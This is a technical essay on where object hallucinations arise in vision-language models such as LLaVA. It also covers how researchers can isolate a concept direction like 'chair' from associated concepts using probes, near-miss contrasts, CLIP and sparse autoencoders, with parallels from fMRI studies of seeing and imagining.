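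Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Repetition has a similar effect, because a first mention gets more attention than later ones and the models repeat real objects more often than false ones. Among first mentions at the same position, the difference in attention between real and false objects largely disappeared.

Attention from individual heads is more informative than total attention. Zohrabi and colleagues use per-head attention as one input to their detector. *Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature* (2026) describes a pattern spread across the model's attention that identifies false objects even when the model is confident about them. In one test, a decoding method based on this pattern reduced false objects by 43.6% and kept 99.6% of the correctly mentioned ones.

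### Where an absent object enters a vision-language model

A vision-language model (VLM) such as LLaVA has a vision encoder, which turns the picture into tokens, and a language model, which reads those tokens followed by the question. If the VLM reports a chair that isn't in the picture, the error could start in the encoder, in the language model's processing of the image, or in the text.

#### Missed objects and invented ones

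Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *NoLan*, attribute such errors mainly to the language part of the model. They took yes-or-no questions that LLaVA-1.5 had answered wrongly about whether an object was present in an image. LLaVA's vision encoder comes from CLIP, so they used CLIP to compare each image with a text such as "A photo of an elephant". In 83% of these cases, CLIP judged correctly whether the object was present. They conclude that the encoder detects objects reliably even when LLaVA answers wrongly.

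That 83% is less impressive than it looks. Ren and colleagues also report a precision of 83.7% and a recall of 98.3%, and the three figures together determine how the cases divide. For every 1,000 questions that LLaVA got wrong, the numbers are approximately:

| | CLIP: "present" | CLIP: "absent" |
|---|---|---|
| Object present, and LLaVA missed it | 803 | 14 |
| Object absent, and LLaVA reported it | 156 | 27 |

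The object was present in about 82% of the cases, so a detector that always answered "present" would have scored nearly as well as CLIP. When LLaVA reported an absent object, CLIP made the same mistake about 85% of the time. A stricter threshold on the CLIP score might have reduced these errors. The experiment is good evidence that LLaVA misses objects its encoder has detected, but not that the encoder is correct when LLaVA reports an absent object.

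Their other experiment compared LLaVA's answers with those its language part gave to the question alone. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_m \,\|\, p_u) = \sum_y p_m(y)\,\log\frac{p_m(y)}{p_u(y)},$$

where $p_m$ gives the probabilities of the possible next tokens with the image and $p_u$ gives them without it. The divergence averaged 1.20 for correct answers and 0.46 for wrong ones, so the wrong answers were closer to what the model would have said without looking. But if most of these errors were also missed objects, the result mainly reflects a default answer of "no". The question "Is there a chair in the image?" also says nothing about a dining room, so a guess based on the dining room can't come from the question alone.

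NoLan tries to reduce the influence of the text by adjusting the scores (logits) from which the model chooses its next token:

$$l' = l_m + \alpha\,(l_m - l_u).$$

Here $l_m$ is a token's score with the image, $l_u$ is its score without it, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose "chair" scores 3 with the image and 2 without, while "plant" scores 2.8 and 0.5. With $\alpha = 1$, "chair" becomes 4 and "plant" becomes 5.1, so the model now chooses "plant", whose score the image raised more. But if "chair" scored only 0.5 without the image and a visible table raised it to 3, the adjustment would raise it further, to 5.5. The subtraction removes what the text contributes but leaves associations that start from something visible.

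The method raised LLaVA's accuracy from 79.0% to 83.8% on questions divided equally between present objects and absent objects that often occur with the visible ones. *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens* (2026) found that a different method, emphasising words that draw on the image, made models recognise more objects but also report more false ones. This suggests that some of the errors come from the image side.

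#### A bench that was not in the picture

Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Decoding for Hallucination-Resistant Multimodal Large Language Models*, trained a linear probe to predict from a token's activations which objects LLaVA would mention. They applied it to a photograph of a skateboarder. The photograph contained no benches, but LLaVA's description included two. Before LLaVA had written anything, the probe gave "bench" a high probability at some of the image patches. Tan and colleagues suggest that the error may have begun while the model was processing the image.

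The words LLaVA wrote can't have caused the bench activity at those patches. The image comes before the question and the answer, and each token can receive information only from earlier tokens.

The language part could still have caused this result, because the probe used activations from all of that part's layers. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) found that the language part mostly uses information already in a patch, but can add information when the encoder represents the patch poorly. It might have added a bench to an unclear patch in the same way. The labels also came from LLaVA's output, so the probe may have learned to recognise scenes for which that output tends to include benches. The evidence also comes from only one conversation.

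Some of NoLan's improvement probably has nothing to do with language. Ren and colleagues sampled from LLaVA's full range of answers, and their adjustment also makes the sampling less random, which can reduce errors by itself. NoLan raised accuracy on randomly chosen objects from 83.3% to 87.1%, but Tan and colleagues measured 89.0% for unmodified LLaVA-1.5 on the same type of question, with sampling that nearly always picks the most likely answer. The prompts may have differed between the two studies.

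#### Restoring one component at a time

Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, looked inside the language part of five VLMs. They used questions about absent objects that often occur with the visible ones, and ran each question in three ways:

1. Run the model normally and save its activations.
2. Run it again with enough noise on the image tokens to reduce its accuracy to chance.
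3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one component to its saved activation.

They measured the component's effect as

$$\text{IE} = \Delta_{\text{restored}} - \Delta_{\text{noisy}},$$

where $\Delta$ is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the wrong one. Components with a larger effect on correctly answered questions form what they call the grounding pathway. Those with a larger effect on wrongly answered questions form the hallucination pathway.

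Reducing the output of the hallucination pathway, or of its ten strongest components in one model, cut false objects by 40% to 76% and lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points. Reducing the output of the same number of randomly chosen components did not help. Switching off the grounding pathway reduced the models' accuracy to chance. The language part therefore affects whether a false object appears in the answer.

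The grounding pathway's results are harder to interpret. On correctly answered questions, 61% to 83% of its components' effects favoured the right answer, compared with 21% to 33% on wrongly answered ones. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model's expectations from language had redirected these components. However, the measure would show a similar reversal if the image tokens had wrongly encoded a chair from the start.

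Suppose $\Delta$ is 0 in the noisy run. Restoring a component that carries part of the image's information might raise $\Delta$ to 0.5 if the model normally answers correctly, with a $\Delta$ of 2, or lower it to −0.5 if the model normally reports a false chair, with a $\Delta$ of −2. Only the image tokens differ between runs, so if restoring image-dependent activity makes the wrong answer more likely, the error must depend partly on the image. The experiment can't show whether the encoder had already made the mistake, because it starts with the encoder's output.

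The answer may also differ between models. In *Where Hallucinations Live*, Hegde, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models and found a particular early-layer circuit for false objects in only ten of them. The circuit occurs in models that represent images with entries from a fixed codebook, and Hegde and colleagues attribute it to the models' architecture and pretraining. Disabling it reduced the share of false objects in descriptions by 31%.

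#### Answers that need no image

The text alone is sometimes enough to produce a VLM's answer to a question about an image. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) asked VLMs questions with and without the image, and labelled an answer a "mirage" if it stayed much the same without it. They also paraphrased the questions to find pairs about the same image where only one wording produced a mirage. On radiology questions, a linear probe on a Qwen3 model's activations distinguished mirages from non-mirages with 72% accuracy, compared with 59% for a classifier given only the words of the responses.

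Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that mirages have two causes. In one, the model answers from patterns in the text. In the other, it forms a false visual representation and answers as if it had seen something. They base this partly on how much a question helps the model without an image:

$$\text{PHI}(Q) = \log p(a^* \mid Q) - \log p(a^* \mid Q_\emptyset),$$

where $a^*$ is the correct answer and $Q_\emptyset$ is a prompt with no content, such as "What is the answer?" In one model the average was 1.20 on a set of university-level questions, so their text was a considerable help. On the radiology questions it was −0.41. The text made the correct answer less likely, yet mirages were common, which the researchers take as a sign of false images. They describe this as a hypothesis that still needs causal tests.

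If a model is asked "What colour is the chair?" about a photograph without a chair, it might answer "brown" because that is a common answer. The question itself would raise the chair score only if the model also produced activity like that for a visible chair.

Ben-Levi and colleagues found no sign of mirages in the vision encoder. This supports Ren and colleagues less than it seems to, because both questions in each matched pair concern the same image. An encoder that receives only the image gives the same output for both questions, even if it has made a mistake.

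#### Finding the source of a false chair

NoLan and the bench probe conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Most of the errors in NoLan's encoder test were missed objects, while the bench was an invented object. Neither study separates how much the encoder and the language part each contribute to invented objects. The circuit experiments give strong evidence that the language part can amplify or suppress a false object, wherever it began.

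A researcher could narrow down the source by training a chair probe at three stages of the model. The labels should record what the photographs contain, unlike those in the bench experiment. For a photograph in which the model reports a false chair, the three chair scores would suggest different sources:

| Encoder output | Image tokens in the language part | Answer | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
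| High | High | High | The encoder's response to something in the picture |
| Low | High | High | The language part's processing of the image |
| Low | Low | High | The question, the words written so far, or associations added while answering |

This works only for models that place the image before the text, as LLaVA does. A low score is weaker evidence than a high one, because the encoder may represent the chair in a form that a linear probe can't detect. If the encoder's score is high, hiding the table in the photograph would test whether the table caused it.

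### Forward and backward signals in the brain

Neuroscientists have asked a similar question about seeing and imagining, which activate some of the same brain regions. *Where Bottom-up Meets Top-down* (Mechelli, Price and colleagues, 2004) reanalysed fMRI scans of five people from Ishai and colleagues' comparison of seen and imagined faces, houses and chairs. The aim was to find out whether the signals that activated the chair region came forward from early visual areas or backward from the front of the brain.

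They used dynamic causal modelling, which estimates how strongly activity in one region influences activity in another. Its basic equation is

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = \Big(A + \sum_j u_j B^{(j)}\Big) z + C u.$$

Here $z$ is the activity in each region, $A$ holds the baseline strength of the links between regions, and $B^{(j)}$ is how much those links change for category $j$. The inputs $u$ indicate which category a person is seeing or imagining, and $C$ determines which regions receive them.

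While people viewed pictures, the chair region's link from the inferior occipital cortex, an early visual area, was strongest for chairs. Its link from the prefrontal cortex hardly depended on the category of the picture. The table shows how much each link strengthened for chairs relative to faces and houses.

| Link to the chair region | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Person 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
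| From inferior occipital cortex | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| From prefrontal cortex | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | −0.02 |

In all five people, the link from the prefrontal cortex to the chair region was strongest when they imagined chairs. Likewise, the link to the face region was strongest for imagined faces, and the link to the house region for imagined houses. The parietal cortex also influenced these regions, but about equally for every category, so Mechelli and colleagues suggest that it provides general attention while the prefrontal cortex helps retrieve the particular object.

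The contrast between forward and backward signals partly reflects how the researchers built the two models. In the model of seeing, input entered through the inferior occipital cortex. In the model of imagining, it entered through the prefrontal and parietal cortex. The researchers left the inferior occipital cortex out of this second model, so it could not have shown a forward signal from that area. The difference between the prefrontal and parietal cortex is more informative, because both received the input but only the prefrontal links depended on the category.

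An association evoked by a visible object may not clearly follow either route. When seeing a table evokes a chair, the signal starts in early visual areas, as it would for a real chair. It could then reach the chair region through the prefrontal cortex, or directly from nearby regions that respond to tables. In the second case, the signal would also come from within the visual system, so the absence of a backward signal would not show that a chair was present.

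## Using words to identify the concept

Researchers can get some help in identifying which concept an activation belongs to by looking at what people call things. This evidence comes from outside the brain or network, and it is useful because neither the strength of the activation nor the route it took identifies the concept.

English speakers use the word "chair" for a swivel chair in an office, an armchair by a fire and a folding chair on a beach, even though the surroundings differ. The argument from linguistic correspondence is therefore that if part of the activation pattern is present for everything people call a chair, and absent for everything they don't, it is a good candidate for the concept.

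The argument works well against activity caused by tables in the photographs, but less well against activity caused by tables the photographs only evoke. If a photograph of a folding chair on a beach still evokes a table, the table activity correlates with the word as reliably as the seat activity does.

The boundary also depends on the language. French speakers usually call an armchair a *fauteuil* and keep *chaise* for chairs without arms, so a researcher who starts from *chaise* would get a narrower concept than one who starts from "chair".

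### Names and near misses

A near miss is an object that resembles a chair, or serves the same purpose, but that speakers call something else. Stools, benches and small sofas are near misses. With them, the procedure is:

1. Show speakers many objects, including near misses, and record what they call each one. Use cut-out pictures, because a stool at a dining table might tempt people to say "chair".
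2. Photograph the chairs and the near misses in the same settings, and record the activations.
3. Subtract the average for the near misses from the average for the chairs.
4. Do the same with text, using sentences that contain the word and descriptions that do not.
5. Keep the part of the contrast activation that images and text share.

Subtracting the response to a near miss can cancel evoked activity, which subtracting the response to an empty room cannot do. In the three-axis example, a lone chair gives (1, 0.4, 0.3) on the axes for chair, table and room. Suppose a lone stool gives (0.3, 0.4, 0.3), because stools also evoke tables and dining rooms. Subtracting the stool's values from the chair's leaves (0.7, 0, 0). If this is the concept direction, a lone table scores 40% as high as a lone chair, down from 71% with the matched contrast. The remaining 40% comes from chair activity that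 the table evokes.

But the subtraction also removes whatever chairs and stools have in common, including the seat. In a real network, what remains might mostly represent the back. That direction would separate chairs from stools well but represent a chair poorly, so near misses such as stools are more useful for finding the concept's boundary than its content.

### Getting the right meaning of "chair"

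The word "chair" can mean a piece of furniture or the person who leads a meeting. If a researcher averages activations for the word over ordinary text, the average will include activations for both meanings.

Context usually determines which meaning of a word a model represents. Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro (2026), in *The Elephant in the Question*, tested this in four models that generate both text and images. They took the activation at one word, rescaled it, and put it in place of "thing" in the request "a photo of a thing", and the model's image generator drew the result. For 20 words with two meanings, they wrote sentences that used both, such as one with a whiskered seal and a red wax seal. Three of the models drew both meanings correctly for 15 of the 20 words on average, and the fourth for 12.5. A researcher should therefore record the activation at "chair" in sentences about furniture,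 and never from the word on its own.

Descriptions avoid the ambiguous word. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, gave language models a description of an object and asked for its name. LLaMA3-70B produced the exact word 79.5% of the time after one worked example and 89.5% after 24. With more examples, the similarities among its activations for different objects also came closer to those measured after 120 examples. The correlation was 0.80 after one example and 0.97 after 24. So a description can lead a model to much the same concept in different contexts.

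The description must leave out the associations, though. "A raised seat with a back, for one person" describes a chair by the features that make it a chair. "What you sit on at a table" would make the word just as easy to guess, but it puts the table back into the input.

### Comparing pictures with text in CLIP

CLIP, the model that turns images and text into comparable vectors, lets a researcher use a phrase such as "a photo of a chair" as a concept direction for images. Efird, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Shared Decodable Concepts and Their Negations in the Brain*, give the training objective in a general form. For $M$ pairs of images and captions with vectors $a_i$ and $b_i$, one half of it is

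$$L = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\log\frac{e^{\cos(a_i,b_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{\cos(a_i,b_j)/\tau}},$$

and the other half swaps images and captions. The fraction is the probability of choosing the right caption for image $i$, and $\tau$ controls how much small differences in similarity matter. If there are only two captions, with similarities of 0.3 and 0.2, and $\tau$ is 0.05, the right one gets a probability of 88%.

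This objective does little to make CLIP separate chairs from tables, because most of the wrong captions in a random batch are about things like dogs and buses. A text vector for "chair" that also encodes some association with tables and dining rooms will still match the right photograph, and the association may even help.

Efird and colleagues used CLIP to describe brain activity in words. Using fMRI scans from eight people, they trained a linear model to predict the CLIP vector of the picture a person was looking at. They then grouped voxels from different people that corresponded to similar places in CLIP's space, and looked up the closest pictures and captions. One group lay mostly in the fusiform face area and clearly involved faces, but its pictures often showed people eating, or holding toothbrushes and phones. The label "face" is probably right, but it obscures the possibility that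 these voxels also respond to food and hands.

### Reading activations with the logit lens

A language model chooses its next token by comparing its final activations with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens makes the same comparison at an earlier layer. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to image patches. If $h$ is a patch's activation and $u_v$ is the stored vector for token $v$, the lens gives

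$$p(v) = \frac{e^{u_v\cdot h}}{\sum_k e^{u_k\cdot h}}.$$

Suppose the vocabulary has only "chair", "table" and "room", and each word's vector is 1 on its own axis and 0 elsewhere. The activation for the lone chair then gives "chair" 49%, "table" 27% and "room" 24%. The lens ranks "chair" first, but it also lists "table" when no table is present, because it reads out everything in the activation that matches a word.

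Real patches behave similarly. In *Encoded but Unused* (2026), the lens gave no useful words for image patches of a plate in the early layers, then gave "plate", "white" and "round" from the middle layers on. The lens does not distinguish the word for the object, "plate", from a word for a property the object could lack, such as "white".

The logit lens also misses a lot. In the late layers examined in *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026), it often returned commas and articles for image patches. After the researchers removed a component common to text in general, it returned words such as "bench" and "refrigerator" for the same patches. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 VLMs and found that the logit lens gave an interpretable word for only 24% of image tokens. The paper's own method, which compares each token with stored activations for words in about three million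 captions, raised the figure to 68%.

Those percentages include more than the patches where the method names the object. Krojer and colleagues counted a token as interpretable if one of its top five words described something visible in the patch, something conceptually related, or something elsewhere in the image. The word "table" on a chair patch could therefore count as a success. This criterion is reasonable for testing whether image tokens resemble language, but a researcher isolating "chair" would have to count "table" as a failure.

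The absence of a concept's name is also weak evidence that the concept is absent. Braun and colleagues asked five models questions such as which continent the biggest land animal lives on, and examined the activation at the word "animal". Their image method recovered the unnamed animal or object for at least two thirds of the questions in each model. The logit lens and two related methods put its name among the ten most likely words for at most four questions per model.

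The same experiments show that the activation at a word can contain concepts other than the one the word names. When Braun and colleagues told one model to think about a bicycle while copying an unrelated sentence, the activation at the word "the" produced a picture of a bicycle in all three attempts. So the activation at "chair" in a sentence about a dinner party may also contain a good deal of information about the party.

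### Keeping what images and text share

Some things that accompany a concept occur only in pictures, such as lighting, and others only in text, such as committees. Keeping only what pictures and text have in common should remove them.

Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, did this for six CLIP-type models with sparse autoencoders. They assumed that a feature $f_k$ for a truly shared concept has the same average squared activation in both:

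$$\mathbb{E}\big[f_k(\text{image})^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[f_k(\text{text})^2\big].$$

During training, they added a small reward when an image and its caption activated the same features. They then deleted the features that were active almost only for images or almost only for text. These features represented things like badly cropped pictures and patterns in names. After the deletion, one of the six models became noticeably worse at matching images with captions, while the other five hardly changed.

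This removes less of the table than one might hope. Suppose the contrast activations for "chair" look like this, with a fourth axis for meetings:

| | Chair | Table | Room | Meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From photographs | 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 |
| From sentences | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Shared part | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

The part shared by images and text no longer includes the room or the meeting, but it still includes the table, because chairs appear with tables in both photographs and text. A photograph of a table alone still scores 69% as high as one of a chair alone, down from 71%. Agreement between images and text is therefore poor evidence that a feature is constitutive.

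#### One direction or two

The method also assumes that the concept has the same direction in image vectors as in text vectors. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Same Concept, Different Directions*. They trained one autoencoder on CLIP's image vectors and another on its text vectors. For each of 65 object categories, they chose the image feature and the text feature that best detected it. The average cosine between the two directions was only 0.49.

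Part of that gap could be noise, since an autoencoder finds somewhat different features each time it is trained. But when Lee and colleagues compared two autoencoders trained on the same kind of input, matching features had a cosine similarity of about 0.83, compared with 0.44 between images and text. Among the features that recurred most consistently, the similarity between images and text was about 0.73. So the directions for images and text seem to differ, though perhaps less than the average over all features suggests.

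If both must share one direction, the best choice lies halfway between them and loses $(1-\rho)/2$ of each one's squared length, where $\rho$ is their cosine. At a cosine of 0.49, that is about a quarter. Lee and colleagues instead keep the two autoencoders separate and match their features afterwards. This paired the right features for 29 of the 65 categories, fewer than half, compared with 18 for a shared autoencoder trained with Dhimoïla and colleagues' reward.

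#### Different places, similar differences

Results from other models help explain how image and text activations can be far apart and still correspond. In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) studied three models that write text and draw images with the same weights. They built contrast activations for eight concepts, such as happy against sad, once from sentences and once from images. In one model, the average activation for happy images was over ten times as far from the average for happy sentences as from the average for sad images. Yet the happy-minus-sad vectors from images and from sentences had a cosine of 0.47, and the highest cosine for any concept was 0.60.

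Subtraction explains this. If every image activation includes a large component $m_{\text{image}}$ and every text activation includes a different one, $m_{\text{text}}$, then subtracting one image activation from another cancels $m_{\text{image}}$, and subtracting one text activation from another cancels $m_{\text{text}}$. Without these subtractions, comparing the activation for a sentence about a chair with the activation for a photograph of a chair would mostly measure the difference between the two components.

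The vectors also transferred between text and images. In the middle layers of the same model, vectors from text had 84% of the effect on images that vectors from images had, and vectors from images had 74% of the effect on text that vectors from text had. Transfer varied by concept. Across the three models, vectors for object size worked well from text to images but poorly from images to text, and vectors for left and right hardly worked in either direction. Zeng and colleagues tested properties and moods, so it is uncertain how well a vector for an object such as a chair would transfer.

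Two other papers are consistent with partial agreement. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) compares which inputs models treat as similar, and finds that a vision model and a text model differ about three times as much as two models of the same kind. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) notes that emotion vectors can have similar relationships to one another even when the individual directions differ.

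Researchers also disagree about where in a VLM the representations of words and images begin to align. *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026) lists several papers that place this in the middle layers, but agrees with those that find it early. In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) started from a grey image and adjusted it until its activations in Gemma 3 matched those for a word. They then asked another model what the image showed, with a hint about the category. It recognised more than half of the animals at the first layer, but only around 25% of concrete objects in the early layers. These are minimum figures, because a failure may only mean that the adjustment went wrong. However, some successes are weaker evidence of alignment, because the image contained the written word instead of a picture.

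### The company that words keep

A direction learned from text can carry the text's own associations into images. Zeng and colleagues built a vector from pairs such as "I need to go" and "I gotta go", which differ only in formality. When they added it during image generation, people appeared in more formal clothes and the design became more luxurious and minimalist. A vector for French versus English produced mansard roofs and a vintage car. The sentences didn't need to mention clothes or roofs to have these effects. A text vector for "chair" could similarly bring a table or a meeting room into an image.

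#### Mathematical concepts as a test

Measuring how much of a text-based direction is mere association is hard when nobody can define the concept exactly. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, avoided this problem by using mathematical concepts, which have exact definitions. For example, a group is a set with an operation that obeys certain rules, and an abelian group is a group in which the order of the elements being combined doesn't matter. Every abelian group is a group, but some groups are not abelian.

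Gangloff had a language model write up to 90 short texts about each of 201 mathematical concepts. Each concept's vector was the average activation at the last token of its texts, minus the average over all concepts. From about a quarter of the way through the networks onward, these vectors separated texts about their concept from other texts with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.79. Simple statistics of the words and word pairs in the same texts reached 0.98.

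Separation alone therefore does not show that a vector represents the concept. Texts about groups and texts about trees use different words, so a vector that follows vocabulary would separate them too. But the comparison doesn't prove that the vectors contain only vocabulary, because the word statistics used the whole text while the vectors used one position. Among texts that the word statistics scored about equally, the vectors still reached 0.59 to 0.64. However, the word statistics themselves reached 0.86 on those texts, so some differences in vocabulary remained.

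Gangloff's other tests are more damaging. Related concepts had similar vectors, but this similarity disappeared after he removed what the word statistics explained. The vectors also did not show which concept includes the other, since texts about a structure scored no higher on a broader structure that includes it than on an unrelated one equally far away. The equivalent for furniture would be "chair" and "furniture" vectors that are close together but don't show that a chair is a kind of furniture, rather than the reverse.

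The language models did contain this information. A probe trained on statements such as "x is an abelian group" distinguished true statements from near misses, in which x belonged only to the broader class. Its AUROC was about 0.85 in the smaller model and 0.98 in the larger one, even for structures not in its training data.

Gangloff then built a new vector from questions about whether an object belongs to a structure. He recorded the activation at the object's name and subtracted the average for objects that do not belong. On these questions, the new vector separated members from non-members with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.89, while the ordinary concept vector scored between 0.44 and 0.52. So an average difference can capture membership if the comparison depends on membership. The new vector was still far from a definition, because it failed on at least four of the six closest pairs when he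 tested it on ordinary texts about the objects.

The direction for a concept can also differ from the direction that makes the model write the concept's name. Gangloff found that the two were nearly perpendicular for mathematical concepts, with cosines between −0.08 and 0.11. The logit lens identifies directions that favour a word, so it could miss a concept that the model represents in another way.

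#### Associations from text and from pictures in the brain

People learn about chairs from more than text, so text associations may matter less in the brain. Bonner and Epstein's photograph statistics predicted brain responses best in a scene region, and their text statistics did so in nearby object regions. Kim and colleagues found a separate late effect of context only when people had judged that context from pictures.

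*The Stuff of Thought is the Stuff of Experience*, from the Medical College of Wisconsin, describes an fMRI experiment in which Fernandino and colleagues had participants read the names of hundreds of things. The researchers compared the resulting brain patterns with three kinds of similarity between the words. "Plate" is close to "table" based on co-occurrence in text, but closer to "frisbee" based on sensory experience, and it belongs with "spatula" based on category. Each kind of similarity predicted the brain patterns on its own, but co-occurrence and category added nothing once the researchers controlled for experience.

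This makes it unlikely that the brain stores the meaning of "chair" mainly as a list of the words around it. Reading "chair" could still evoke neural activity that represents tables, because people's experience of chairs includes sitting at tables. As with Kim and colleagues' result, the analysis cannot show which explanation accounts for the overlap. Still, the three experiments give little reason to think that text adds many associations of its own to the brain's response, whereas a language model trained only on text gets all its associations from text.

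### When to rely on the word

The word is most useful for choosing the inputs. If 90% of speakers call an armchair a chair but only 30% call a beanbag one, a researcher can include the armchair, leave out the beanbag, and later check whether the concept score is higher for the armchair. The researcher then doesn't have to rely on their own opinion to decide what counts as a chair.

Using the word's own activation as the concept direction is the least reliable way to use the word. For photographs, it is safer to choose the images by name, estimate the direction from their activations, and then remove the table as before. The direction from text can serve as a comparison. If the two directions differ, the cause may be an association, such as the meeting, that occurs in only one of them.

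Some models accept only text, so a researcher has to build the direction from sentences. The near misses should appear in the same contexts as the chairs. For example, the researcher can pair "She pulled a chair up to the dining table" with "She pulled a stool up to the dining table", so that the table and the dining room come up equally often in both sets.

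## Testing whether the concept has been isolated

Four tests can show whether a chair direction still tracks dining rooms, tables or photographic style. The researcher should fix the direction, the layer and any threshold before running the tests on held-out photographs. Otherwise, the researcher may make small adjustments after each failure until the direction passes on those photographs but not on others.

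### Chairs in usual and unusual settings

The researcher starts with a crossed design, using dining rooms and beaches, each with and without a chair. The average chair scores might look like this:

| Result | Dining room, chair | Beach, chair | Dining room, no chair | Beach, no chair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The direction follows the chair | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| The setting adds to the score | 5.5 | 4 | 1.5 | 0 |
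| The direction works only in the usual setting | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the dining room adds 1.5 with or without a chair. The researcher should go back to removing correlated concepts, starting with the table and the room. In the third row, the direction represents what chairs look like in dining rooms, so the researcher should rebuild the contrast using chairs from several settings.

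Comparing chairs on beaches directly with dining rooms that have no chair also helps, because a direction that tracks the object and one that tracks the setting will rank these photographs in opposite orders. A direction that responds only to dining rooms detects chairs with an AUROC of 0.80 in a collection where 80% of the chair photographs and 20% of the others come from dining rooms. Its AUROC falls to 0.5 when the collection has equal numbers of dining rooms with chairs, dining rooms without chairs, beaches with chairs and beaches without chairs. It falls to 0 when the only chairs are on beaches and all the other photographs are of dining rooms.

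Current vision models depend on what usually appears with an object. In *Stranger Things*, Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026) sorted photographs by whether an object appeared with things it is usually seen with or with unlikely ones. Detectors, classifiers and CLIP-type models all did 5.4 to 11.0 percentage points worse on the unlikely combinations. More training data did not reliably help, since a version of CLIP trained on about five times as many images had a larger gap.

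Photographs with odd combinations of objects may be harder for other reasons, so the researchers also generated 5,523 scenes in which they chose the accompanying objects. One classifier's F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.48 as the number of unlikely accompanying objects rose from zero to four, but only from 0.91 to 0.89 when the accompanying objects were usual ones.

To check that the odd scenes were not simply badly drawn, people were asked to list what they saw. They named the main object in 98.3% of scenes where it had no companions and 97.3% of scenes with companions it never has in the training photographs. The classifier's score dropped from 98% to 67%. The people saw an earlier version of the scenes, but the check is worth copying because if people also hesitate over a chair on a beach, its low score may be due to the photograph.

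### New chairs and new places

A second photograph of the same oak chair in the same room is barely a new example, so the researcher should leave out whole groups, such as all rocking chairs or all train interiors, rebuild the direction without them, and test it on them. The lowest result matters as well as the average. If 19 types of chair have an AUROC of 0.98 and one has 0.50, the average is still 0.96.

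If rocking chairs fail even in familiar rooms, the original chairs were too alike, and the researcher should go back to what people call a chair and add more types. If familiar chairs fail on trains, the contrast needs more settings. If stools and benches score as high as chairs, the comparison photographs need more near misses. No score for a beanbag or toy chair counts as a failure, because the researcher left undecided whether these are chairs.

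New photographs should also come from a different source. In *Seeing the Edit*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained several detectors to recognise photographs that one AI image editor had changed. The detectors reached AUROCs of 0.93 to 1.00 on new edits by the same editor, but only 0.41 to 0.70 on another editor's edits of the same photographs. A chair direction built from furniture catalogues could similarly depend on studio lighting, and testing it on more catalogue pictures would not reveal this.

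### Random directions and the table direction

An AUROC means little without a baseline. One way to get a baseline is to shuffle the labels "chair" and "no chair", build a direction using the shuffled labels, and test it on the photographs with their correct labels. Repeating this a few hundred times shows how well a direction can do by chance. If the real direction does hardly better, the researcher needs more photographs or a different layer.

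Probes can also succeed by memorising. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a control for this in language models, in which researchers give each word a random label and train a probe on those labels. If the probe learns the random labels as well as the real ones, its success with the real ones is weak evidence about the model.

The table direction is a harder baseline to beat. In the unmatched collection from earlier, a perfect table detector already has an AUROC of 0.80 for chairs. A chair direction that reaches 0.85 there is not much of an achievement. The researcher should build both directions in the same way and test them on photographs in which chairs and tables occur independently:

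| | AUROC for chairs | AUROC for tables |
|---|---|---|
| Chair direction | Near 1 | Near 0.5 |
| Table direction | Near 0.5 | Near 1 |

If the chair direction also detects tables, the researcher should repeat the step that removes the table direction. An AUROC for tables well below 0.5 is also a failure. It means tables lower the chair score, probably because the comparison photographs contained too much other furniture. If the only failure is that the table direction responds to chairs, the chair direction may still be fine.

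### Why a readable concept may go unused

These tests show whether a researcher can detect chairs from the activations (decodability), but not whether the network uses that information. The researcher fits the probe's weights, and they differ from those of the network's next layer. Suppose two units both respond to chairs, the probe reads the first, and the network's answer depends only on the second. The probe works perfectly, but switching off the first unit doesn't change the network's answer.

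Something similar happens in real models. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke a probe for true and false statements into sparse autoencoder features, then switched off sets of those features in the language model. Switching off a set chosen partly by how active its features were changed the model's behaviour 17.6% of the time, nearly three times as often as switching off the features closest to the probe's direction.

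In VLMs, information about the right answer is often available when the model answers wrongly. *Encoded but Unused* estimates that this was true of 84.4% of one model's errors about colour, material and shape, and 70.0% of another's. Because a probe can find the right answer through a misleading cue, the researchers also calculated a lower bound. They blurred or partly hid the object and counted how often the probe then found nothing:

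$$\text{share of errors with unused evidence} \;\geq\; 1 - \frac{P(\text{probe finds nothing, original image})}{P(\text{probe finds nothing, obscured image})}.$$

If the probe finds nothing in 16% of the errors on the original images and in 70% on the obscured ones, the bound is 77%. The actual bounds were 77.5% and 61.0%. Both depend on obscured images being a fair, or at least cautious, substitute for images whose evidence the model failed to register. Increasing the model's attention to the object corrected errors twice as often where the probe had found evidence, so the model could use at least some of that evidence.

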